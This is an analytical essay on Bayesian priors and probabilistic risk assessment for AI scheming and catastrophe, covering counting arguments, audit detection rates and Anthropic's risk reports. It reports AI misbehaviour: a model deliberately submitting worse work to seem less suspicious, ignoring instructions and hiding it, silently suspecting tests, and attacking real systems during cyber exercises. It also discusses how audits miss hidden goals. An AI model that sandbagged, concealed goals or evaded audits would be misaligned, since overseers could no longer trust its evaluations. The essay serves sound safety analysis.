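The forum post argued that "a random goal" is as badly defined as "a random chord" until someone describes how training produces goals. Counting goals requires a much simpler description of a complicated mind, and simplifying can distort proportions, just as a Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The debate was about goals that would lead an AI to kill everyone, but the objection applies equally to scheming.

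The main opponent replied that training is a real process with a definite result, even if we don't know it, and that goals friendly to humans take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possible goals. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and compared it to counting the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of those organisms would have legs, but evolution produces legs fairly easily.

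The author conceded that counts provide some evidence, though weaker evidence the less they resemble how developers really train models, and that weighting all settings of a network's parameters equally would be a fairly reasonable start. The opponent conceded that there is no fully canonical way to describe the space of goals and that the answer depends almost entirely on the details of training. The opponent's illustrative figures began at one chance in $10^{9999}$ that a random superintelligent network is friendly, then rose to about 20% after training on human text and perhaps 50% after further training. With a change that large, the original count has almost no influence on the final figure.

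The opponent also argued that nobody can avoid having a probability. Someone who would accept a billion dollars if humanity survives, in return for paying one cent if it does not, must have some probability in mind. But accepting that bet only commits a person to a probability of survival above one in 100 billion. They can still hold a set of priors and decline bets at close to even odds, which is roughly how the post's author described their own position.

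### Is a goal the right thing to count?

Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion to apply indifference only to the variables that explain the others, as a possible way to rescue it. If a model's goals explain its behaviour, one could then count goals without also counting the ways of behaving on new examples, and the parallel with memorising would fail. Belrose and Pope reject this because they think "goal" is just a name people give to patterns in what a model does. Training produces many habits that depend on context, and there may be no separate goal inside the model to count.

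Carlsmith answered that people sometimes act because of a goal they have explicitly in mind, such as buying a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. An AI that plans as well as people do may have goals in the same sense. He conceded that if models have goals only in a looser sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. Researchers may be able to investigate which sense applies by examining how models plan, so this question is more promising than how many possible goals to count.

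The critics accept equal probabilities in some cases. A detective with a thousand suspects and no other information has good reason to divide the possibilities by person, because the detective must decide whom to arrest. The critics see no comparable way to divide possible goals. A risk analyst could divide them into schemers and everything else, since that distinction matters to her, but if she gave each side 50% for that reason, the same reasoning would make any property she worried about 50% likely.

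Rejecting indifference does not by itself give a low probability of scheming, so Belrose and Pope need evidence about training to reach 0.1% or less. They briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reason to lower the estimate, but they do not show that the estimate should fall to 0.1%.

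The two estimates are also about slightly different things, since Carlsmith's is conditional on a capable, goal-directed model. Taken at face value, 25% means odds of 1 to 3 and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, a 333-fold difference. Halving the higher odds eight or nine times would roughly close that gap, and Carlsmith's own illustration involves a hundred halvings. Neither side understands training well enough to rule out the other's figure because of a gap this size.

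### What a clean test adds

People who disagreed about how somebody had chosen a chord would still agree on its length once they had measured it. Tests for a hidden goal may not bring people together in this way. Let $q$ be the prior probability that the model has a hidden goal, and let $d$ be the probability that the tests would detect the goal if it existed. Suppose the tests never give a false alarm. A model without the goal then always passes, and a model with it passes with probability $1-d$. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden goal is

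$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+1-q}.$$

| Prior | Tests detect nothing ($d=0$) | $d=0.5$ | $d=0.9$ | $d=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 25% | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

If tests catch a hidden goal with probability $d$, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has one by $1-d$. Getting from Carlsmith's 25% to Belrose and Pope's 0.1% would require tests that catch 99.7% of hidden goals.

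Combining many weaker tests may not get her there, because a model that can pass one may be able to pass them all. If ten tests each had an independent 50% chance of detecting the goal, passing them all would reduce her probability from 25% to 0.03%. But if she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model with a hidden goal could pass any test of this sort, passing all ten would reduce it only to 3%, and further tests would hardly lower it.

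False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence of honesty, because honest models pass less often. If a test with $d=0.9$ also raises an alarm for half of all honest models, passing it reduces the 25% probability only to 6%.

### Dividing the deceptive models

Indifference causes problems for $d$ as well as for $q$. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 1/3 each to a model being honest, detectably deceptive and undetectably deceptive. The model then passes a test that would have caught detectable deception. Honesty and undetectable deception now each have a probability of 1/2, so the probability of deception has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2, but the probability of undetectable deception has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

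A colleague starts with equal probabilities for honesty and deception, then splits the probability of deception equally between detectable and undetectable kinds. After the same test, his probability of deception is 33%, and longer lists of possibilities give other answers.

| How the analyst assigns probability | Deceptive before the test | Deceptive after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to honest, detectable and undetectable | 67% | 50% |
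| Half to honest, a quarter to each kind of deception | 50% | 33% |
| Equally to honest, eight detectable kinds and one undetectable kind | 90% | 50% |
| Equally to honest, one detectable kind and eight undetectable kinds | 90% | 89% |

The analyst's final probability depends heavily on how many kinds of undetectable deception she lists, but not on how many detectable kinds she lists, because the test rules those out. The test provides no evidence about how many undetectable kinds to list, so she needs evidence about how well models can hide their goals.

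### Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published arguments of this form without the numbers. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues from prior expectations, an assessment of the model's behaviour, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. These correspond to $q$, the clean result and $d$. The *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, makes a similar case for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

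Anthropic starts from a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training would not produce a model with coherent harmful goals. This belief rests partly on earlier models, which Anthropic thinks were too poor at hiding things to have concealed such a goal through months of heavy use. The lack of warning signs from those models therefore suggests that Anthropic's training does not usually produce one. For example, if ten earlier models were all known to have no hidden goal, the probability that the next model has one would be 1 in 12 under a uniform prior and 1 in 22 under the Jeffreys prior.

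Those figures apply only if the new model comes from the same process as the old ones. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the model's system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is too quick to expect one model's properties to carry over to the next. A reader adds the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight because software that had worked on Ariane 4 could not handle the values produced by the new rocket's flight path. Anthropic partly agrees, and gives the argument from earlier models less weight than before because Mythos Preview is a larger step up in capability than earlier releases.

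The rest of the prior comes from the training process, as critics of counting say it should. Anthropic searched its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and reports that none scored highly. Its researchers had also tried to make models misaligned on purpose, and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce a coherent or subtle hidden goal. But those experiments used a much less capable model, and the checks on training tasks did not catch every faulty task in time.

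The assessment found no coherent harmful goals, but it did find that Mythos Preview sometimes gets around an obstacle by ignoring instructions. By Anthropic's automated count, the model was also dishonest about this or made it harder to notice in fewer than two in a million completions. Anthropic sees no sign that a hidden goal causes this behaviour, which is usually consistent with trying to finish the assigned task.

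Anthropic gives three possible explanations for the lack of other findings. The model may have no unknown harmful tendencies, it may have hidden them, or the tests may never have triggered them clearly enough for anyone to notice. Anthropic argues separately against the second and third explanations, and concludes "with moderate confidence" that the first is correct. It does not suggest that the three are equally likely, which would mean a 67% chance that the model has an unknown harmful tendency.

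Anthropic argues that the model is not good enough at deliberate hiding. In one test, an investigator tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model could reliably keep it secret. A model with a hidden goal might fail such a test on purpose, which would make the evidence circular. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because results on related tests have improved at a plausible rate from model to model, and a model would have had to fake a score that fitted the trend. But Anthropic cannot rule this out. In one transcript from another test, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted worse work to look less suspicious.

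For tendencies that the tests did not trigger, Anthropic relies mainly on records of employees using the model for real work. The strength of this evidence depends on how narrow the trigger is. Anthropic describes harmful goals as ranging from those active on most inputs to those that only a single prompt would set off. Suppose that testers run 10,000 independent inputs and would recognise the goal whenever it became active. They would almost certainly find a goal that one input in 1,000 triggers, but they would have a 90% chance of missing one that a single input in 100,000 triggers. So even a yes-or-no question about a hidden goal can depend on a trigger rate too low for the tests to measure.

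### How often do audits work?

Anthropic has some direct evidence about $d$, because its researchers have trained or instructed models to misbehave and then checked whether an audit would detect the misbehaviour. In the latest exercise, the audit missed a model that misbehaved only under conditions the audit did not create. Anthropic says that audits succeeded in all the earlier exercises, although in one an automated auditor found only seven out of ten planted behaviours. Counting every model or planted behaviour separately, auditors caught 15 out of 19.

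With a uniform prior for $d$, that record gives an average detection probability of 76%, and with the Jeffreys prior it gives 78%. In both cases, a clean audit would reduce a 25% probability of a hidden goal to about 7%. The result depends much more on which exercises are included than on which of these two priors is used. If a hidden goal in Mythos Preview would most resemble the latest exercise, the relevant record is no detections in one attempt. The Jeffreys prior then gives $d=0.25$, and a clean audit reduces the 25% only to 20%.

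The figure of 15 out of 19 may be too favourable, because the researchers worked hard to make the bad behaviour difficult to discover in only one of the major exercises, and they used less capable models than Mythos Preview. It may also be too harsh, because the audit is only one of several checks. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's activity detected the harmful behaviour that the latest audit missed, and its checks on training data flagged the data used to produce that behaviour.

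In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz makes the more basic criticism that a model this capable was bound to appear well aligned, whether or not it was, because it had the incentive and the ability to do so. This puts $d$ close to zero in the formula, so a clean result leaves the prior where it was. The criticism does not imply that a hidden goal is likely, since a prior of 0.1% would also stay the same. It is also stronger than the password test supports, since the model in that test was clearly instructed to keep a secret and still gave it away.

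The model's knowledge of its tests is harder to assess. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. The effect on $d$ depends on which tests raised the suspicions, so an analyst can't simply reduce $d$ by 29%. If the suspicions were spread at random, the other 71% of a large set of transcripts would still provide plenty of chances to detect a goal. But $d$ could be close to zero if they were concentrated in the tests that would otherwise reveal a hidden goal.

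Anthropic suppressed a model's internal signals associated with suspecting a test. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. The second result is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a hidden goal.

### From "very low" to "low"

These assessments give their conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating for Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. For Mythos Preview it was "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes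 settings to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

These ratings show a direction, but a PRA multiplies numbers. If the audits found nothing, someone who started at 25% and trusted them to catch 99% of hidden goals would now put the probability of a hidden goal at 0.3%, and someone who trusted them to catch 90% would put it at 3%. Both might call the result "very low", although the second would contribute ten times as much risk. Stating $q$ and $d$ separately, even as rough ranges, would let outsiders see whether they disagree with Anthropic about training or about the tests.

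The ratings also combine the chance that a model would attempt something harmful with the chance that it would succeed, so they can rise without any change in the probability of a hidden goal. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model yet and probably its riskiest in this respect. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

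Some misbehaviour is a reason to raise the estimated rate of reckless actions but barely changes the probability that a model is scheming. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reviewed in 2026, for example, its models took offensive actions. Anthropic judged these actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given. In one case the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. An over-eager model would behave like this with or without a hidden goal, and a careful schemer would have good reason to avoid such conspicuous behaviour.

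## Risk models with many uncertain steps

Harm from an AI model usually takes several steps. A hidden goal, for example, does damage only if the model acts on it, nobody notices in time, and the remaining safeguards fail. In a full risk assessment, an analyst assigns each step a probability and multiplies them, but for most steps there are hardly any data. If she fills every gap with a prior meant to express ignorance, the result is a fairly confident statement that the risk is low.

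### Six unknown probabilities

Suppose that harm requires six steps and the analyst gives the probability of each an independent uniform prior between 0 and 1. Each prior has a mean of 1/2, so the mean risk is $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%. Most of the weight lies lower still. The chance that the risk $R$ is below a value $r$ is

$$P(R<r)=r\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{(-\ln r)^k}{k!},$$

which gives a median of about 0.3%, a 68% chance that the risk is below 1%, and a 97% chance that it is below 10%. If she had put one uniform prior on the total risk, those chances would have been 1% and 10%.

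| Prior | Mean risk | Median risk | Chance that the risk is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the total risk | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Six independent steps, each uniform | 1.6% | 0.3% | 68% |
| Six independent steps, each Jeffreys | 1.6% | 0.05% | 79% |
| Twelve independent steps, each uniform | 0.02% | 0.0009% | 99.7% |
| Six steps that share one unknown probability, uniform | 14% | 1.6% | 46% |

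Switching to the Jeffreys prior doesn't change the mean but lowers the median about sevenfold. The number of steps matters far more. Dividing each step into two cuts the mean by a factor of 64, even though the analyst has learned nothing. To avoid this, she would need to choose priors for the two halves so that the product of their probabilities is still uniformly distributed, which would give each half a mean of about 71% instead of 50%. Indifference again depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities, and here a more detailed diagram produces a lower mean.

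Alternative routes to the same harm raise the estimated risk instead. If any one of six independent routes is enough to cause the harm, the same uniform priors give a mean risk of 98.4%. Ignorance about the parts can therefore look like safety or near-certain harm, depending on whether the risk model requires all of them or only one.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) discuss how finely to divide a risk model into steps. They prefer narrow steps because experts can estimate them more easily and a benchmark can measure the skill each one needs. But they warn that a detailed diagram misses ways of succeeding that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate. They stop dividing once an expert can estimate each step, and they keep a step whole if there are data on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it. These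 rules are sensible when somebody knows something about the steps, but they give no stopping point for steps that nobody can estimate.

### When the steps share a cause

The low figures also depend on the assumption that the steps are independent. If one unknown, such as the model's general ability, determines the probability of all six steps, the risk is $p^6$ with a single uniform $p$. Its mean is 1/7, or 14%, nine times the independent figure. Even if the analyst thinks there is only a 10% chance that the steps share one unknown probability, and otherwise treats them as independent, her mean rises from 1.6% to 2.8%.

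Dependence can also lower the risk. Suppose an attack has two steps, and whatever makes one easier makes the other harder, so their probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$. With a uniform prior for $p$, the mean chance of completing both is 1/6, compared with 1/4 for independent steps.

Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. This accounts for one kind of dependence, since an attacker who has broken into a network has already shown some skill, but not for ignorance that affects several estimates at once. They give the example of tests that understate what a model can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed, as a scheming model might. They expect the probability of such an understatement to outweigh every other parameter once analysts include it.

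Suppose an attack requires six steps, and tests suggest that each has a 30% chance of success. The attack would then succeed 0.07% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that the tests were misleading and each step's true chance of success is 60%, the expected risk is about 1%, roughly 14 times higher. About 94% of that risk comes from the case in which the tests were wrong.

A sensitivity analysis that changes one step at a time would miss the effect of dependence between steps. In the model with six uniform steps, setting any one step's probability to 1 only doubles the mean risk, to 3.1%, whereas giving all six steps the same unknown probability raises it to 14%.

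Murray and colleagues acknowledge another missing relationship, between the number of attackers and their chance of success. More people will presumably try an attack that is likely to work. If 10 and 100 attempts a year are equally likely, and so are a 1% and a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks a year is about 3 if the two quantities are unrelated and about 5 if they rise together.

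### Experts in place of data

Where data are lacking, this method relies mainly on expert opinion. Murray and colleagues developed it for cyberattacks, where the risk depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage. They first use historical records to estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they ask how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability.

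A model's ability is defined by the hardest benchmark task it can reliably solve. For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each expert gives a best guess for the parameter being estimated, its lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them separately. This procedure, known as the IDEA protocol, is meant to reduce overconfidence, but one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

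Fitting a beta distribution to each expert's answers about a probability gives a prior whose parameters show how much weight the opinion carries. If an expert's best guess is 30% and she is 90% sure that the probability is between 14% and 56%, the fit is about Beta(4, 8), equivalent to twelve imaginary tests. If she had given a range of 25% to 35%, her opinion would have carried the weight of more than 200 tests. Because nobody ran these tests, it matters a great deal whether experts are right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

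For quantities such as damage, the method uses a stretched beta distribution called PERT, with mean

$$\frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fitted minimum and maximum and $m$ is the most likely value. With a minimum of \$1 million, a most likely value of \$5 million and a maximum of \$100 million, the mean is \$20 million. Doubling the maximum raises it to \$37 million, so the mean can depend mostly on the end of the range about which the expert knows least. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates risks with extreme tails and recommend modelling those separately.

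A simulation then draws a value for every parameter, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. It takes all the values in one run from the same expert, which has a large effect on the result when experts disagree. If one expert gives each of six steps a 20% chance and another gives each 80%, drawing from one expert at a time gives a mean risk of 13%. Averaging their estimates for each step first gives 50% per step and a mean risk of 1.6%.

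To save time, Murray and colleagues also use a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and average their answers. In trials, the simulated estimates closely followed the trend of one of two human groups. On two benchmarks of similar skills, the simulated estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. These checks measure agreement, so they don't show that either the people or the model were right. Simulated experts are likely to share mistakes because the same model produces them all. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, fifty of them provide only about as much information as two independent experts.

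The checks on human judgment are also limited. In one, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that he could spot a bad estimate, but he was only one person, and his field has many past attacks to compare estimates against. Murray and colleagues believe the method will also work for loss of control over AI, which has no such history.

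They suggest two sensitivity analyses. One finds the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk estimate, and the other finds the disagreement between experts that matters most. A developer could use either to choose the next experiment, but neither would reveal a link between steps that the analyst had left out of the diagram.

### When the product is confidence in safety

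A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Multiplying the probabilities of its claims works against the developer because it lowers the probability of the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to the argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They had a language model play a panel of experts to estimate the probability that each basic claim in the argument is true, then combined these estimates into a probability for the argument's conclusion.

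For a seven-part fragment of the argument, 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each part, whether calculated by multiplying the seven probabilities or by adding the seven doubts of 0.7%. With 70 parts, each would need about 99.93%. An analyst who gave each of the original seven parts a uniform prior would have a mean confidence of 0.8% in the whole fragment. Uniform priors therefore give a low probability of harm in a risk model whose steps must all occur, but also a low probability of safety in a safety case whose parts must all hold.

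Dependence between the parts also matters. If each of the seven parts has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all seven are sound is at least 65%, however they are related. It is about 70% if the parts are independent, and 95% if they would all fail together or not at all. Barrett and colleagues caution that their own figures assume independent claims that must all be true, and suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

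If two independent arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But if half of each argument's chance of being wrong comes from a shared assumption, such as that the model did not hide its abilities, the chance that both are wrong is still about 5%. Adding arguments is therefore worthwhile only if they could fail for different reasons.

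Barrett and colleagues rank the possible objections to a safety case instead of running a standard sensitivity analysis. They consider how much each objection would reduce confidence in the conclusion, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. The ranking can be useful even when the probabilities are rough, because a developer only needs to know which objection to investigate next.

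### A prior that evidence keeps updating

The assessments so far are made before release or at fixed points afterwards. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that would update its estimates after every interaction between a deployed model and its users. The system divides the risk among the training data, the hardware and the model itself, and adds the three parts instead of multiplying them.

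Each part has an unseen risk level with a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior. Before deployment, assessors would set the prior from properties such as the source and quality of the data, the computing power available, and the model's robustness. When assessors know little, Banerjee and Raju recommend using a very wide prior and testing how much it affects the results.

One example of the system's use involves an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The assistant confidently tells a clinician, without citing a source, that two drugs need no special monitoring. The system had given answers of that kind a 4% probability, so it flags the exchange. It then puts the risk level of the data at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which means a 98% chance that the level is above zero. This exceeds the 30% limit, so the system blocks a doubtful source and requires two approved sources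 to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

These numbers are illustrative, and Banerjee and Raju do not derive them from a particular prior. Suppose they reflect the evidence alone. With a very wide prior, the chance stays at 98%. An assessor who trusted the data sources might instead centre the prior on −1, with the same standard deviation as the evidence. The chance would then be 8%, and the system would leave the source alone.

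A wide prior is not neutral either. If it is centred on zero, it gives a 50% chance that the value is above zero before any evidence arrives, however wide it is. That exceeds the example's limits for all three parts, so the system would start by treating them all as too risky. Zero on this scale has no meaning until somebody links it to real harm. Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the system in an experiment.

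They do prove guarantees about it, but under assumptions that each deployment would have to justify. One guarantee is that all three parts will stay within their limits for a stated period, if the system's estimated probabilities of a breach are accurate. The proof adds up the doubts for each part at each time step, as in a safety case. To be 95% sure over 100 steps, with the remaining 5% divided evenly, the system must keep the chance of a breach to one in 6,000 for each part at each step.

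### Failures that the diagram leaves out

These calculations cover only the causes that somebody thought of. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) give the example of the Space Shuttle, whose early PRA identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. Both fatal accidents involved interactions that engineers had underestimated. In one, hot gas leaked from a booster joint onto the external fuel tank. In the other, foam from the external tank broke the edge of a wing.

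They propose adding an "unknown causes" branch to the diagram, joined by "or". If $P_K$ is the probability of failure from known causes and $P_T$ the probability of failure from any cause, and the two sorts of cause act independently, the unknown causes have probability

$$P_U=\frac{P_T-P_K}{1-P_K}.$$

The prior for $P_U$ therefore comes from what engineers believe about the system as a whole. For example, new rockets have rarely failed less than once in 200 launches, so an engineer would doubt that a new design fails less than once in 500, even if the diagram implies it. In a worked example, the known causes have a mean probability of 0.1 and the engineers' estimate for the whole system is 0.3. Everett and Dezfuli assume that a system worse than expected in one respect is also worse in the other, and get a mean of 0.23 for unknown causes, with a distribution close to Beta(7.9, 27).

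The engineers should also revise their overall figure after seeing the PRA. Everett and Dezfuli add a prior for completeness, the share of the total risk that the analysis found. In the example its mean is 30%, so the 0.1 from known causes implies a total of about 0.33, close to the engineers' own 0.3. If the engineers thought the PRA had found 90% of the risk, the implied total would be only 0.11, which conflicts with their 0.3. The two priors may also rest on the same history of earlier systems. If so, the calculation counts that history twice and its result is too certain.

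Operating experience reduces the estimated risk from unknown causes, because a high-probability cause would probably have produced a failure during a long run of flights. A run of successes hardly changes a standard PRA estimate, which is calculated from data on components. Everett and Dezfuli make this point without a calculation, but their beta distribution makes one easy. If known and unknown causes are treated separately, 20 flights without a failure change Beta(7.9, 27) to Beta(7.9, 47), and the mean falls from 0.23 to 0.14. After 100 flights without a failure, the mean is 0.06.

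Murray and colleagues recognise the need for a term for unknown causes but set it to zero for simplicity. In a model of a rare AI catastrophe, it could easily be the largest term. Suppose the paths in the diagram add up to a rate of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and ten years of use have passed without one. With the Jeffreys prior for a rate, the estimated rate of catastrophes from unknown causes is 0.05 a year, 500 times the rate from the whole diagram. With a constrained noninformative prior whose mean is one in 1,000 years, the estimate is about 0.001 a year, still ten times the diagram's rate.

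Rocket engineers can use launch records to narrow the range of plausible probabilities for a branch of a risk model, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Leaving a branch out does not avoid the need for a prior, because it sets the branch's probability to zero, which is a very confident prior.

### One distribution, a range or a rating

Some analysts doubt that inputs based on so much guesswork should produce a single distribution. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of using a prior distribution. The assessors examine a model's capabilities, knowledge and available tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. Critics can then change an assumption and see how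 the estimates change.

Murray and colleagues summarise the likelihood of a harmful scenario as the probability that the capability exists, times the probability that somebody misuses it, times the probability that harm results. Multiplying uncertain probabilities widens the relative range. If each probability lies between 1% and 10%, a tenfold range, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand, a thousandfold range.

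An analyst who spread her belief evenly over the logarithm of each value within its band, and treated the three values as independent, would get a 90% interval from about 5 in a million to 2 in 10,000. This interval spans a factor of about 46 instead of 1,000. The extra precision comes entirely from those two assumptions, because the bands give no information about where the true values fall within them or whether the three errors are correlated.

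Ranges can become too wide to be useful if the analyst admits too much ignorance, just as a set of priors can be too wide to learn from. In the six-step example, if each probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the risk. If each lies between 20% and 80%, the risk is between 0.006% and 26%. A regulator with a limit of 1% could not decide from that range, but she would see that the evidence doesn't establish whether the risk is under the limit. The single distribution might mislead her, since its mean of 1.6% is over the limit and its median of 0.3% is under it.

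Risk scientists also suggest reporting how good the knowledge behind a probability is. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, describe a scheme that rates this knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. They also accept probability ranges, and recommend comparing them with familiar events. For example, a probability between 25% and 50% lies between the chance of two heads in two coin tosses and the chance of heads in one toss. They report some agreement in the field that a probability informs people better when it comes with a rating of the knowledge behind it than when it comes with other statements of uncertainty.

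A rating of the strength of knowledge behind a probability gives a decision-maker information that the probability leaves out. Suppose two systems each have an estimated failure rate of 1.6%, one because it failed 160 of 10,000 tests and the other because an analyst multiplied six uniform priors. Each then handles 100 tasks without failing. The estimate for the tested system stays at 1.6%, while the other falls to about 0.3%. Because knowledge about the second system is weak, a little evidence changes its estimate a lot. A regulator who saw only the two equal percentages would not know which system to test further.

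An assessor can do good work and still receive a weak rating. Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment with few data can be better than one with good data and hidden assumptions. But ratings can't be combined mathematically, for example by multiplying "weak" by "moderate", so a PRA that uses them still needs numerical estimates.

Admitting more uncertainty can make a risk estimate less cautious. Wilson and colleagues show this with a common legal test for hiring tools, under which a group is treated unfairly if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. If the expected ratio between the two rates is 85%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the chance of unfairness is 16%, and doubling the standard deviation raises it to 31%. But if the expected ratio is 75%, the same doubling lowers the chance from 84% to 69%. A developer whose tool probably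 fails the test can therefore make it look better by claiming to know less about it.

In a review of research on hiring tools, studies more often erred by reporting no uncertainty. Only one of 21 common fairness metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

### The case against numbers, and the reply

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence credibly, even for a small part of a safety case. Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's subjective probabilities, and few claims about the future warrant 99.3% confidence. Their simulated panel makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but it can make the same mistake every time. They still recommend quantifying confidence, mainly because looking for reasons to doubt the argument improves it.

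Confidence in a safety case is like a forecaster's record. A forecaster may predict a sunny day and add that such predictions are right 95% of the time. The difference between a claim and confidence in it matters when the claim is itself about risk. Suppose a safety case claims that the chance of a disaster is one in 10,000, and the analyst has 95% confidence in the argument. If the real chance is 1% when the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If the analyst can't say anything about the risk in that case, the overall figure could be as high as about 5%.

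Murray and colleagues accept that high confidence in an overall claim is difficult to reach, but think that distributions and simulation make it possible. They are right that it is possible, but this is not reassuring, because the analyst with six uniform priors can say with 97% confidence that the risk is below 10% while knowing nothing about any of the steps. Simulation works out what the priors imply and adds no evidence to them. A confident overall claim deserves trust only if it holds under reasonable changes to the priors, the dependence between steps and the allowance for missing causes.

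Their better argument for numbers is that other people can use them and prove them wrong. Regulators can set a rule like aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours only by stating the requirement as a number. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may disagree by a factor of a hundred without noticing. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyberattack damage tenfold and the damage stays the same, its modelers have to explain why.

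Murray and colleagues, for example, use one of their risk models to predict that once language models can solve nearly all of BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the average criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both encrypts a victim's data and threatens to publish it. Security companies should be able to detect a rise of that size, but linking it to AI would be harder because language models and attacks are changing at the same time. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there would be no trend to check.
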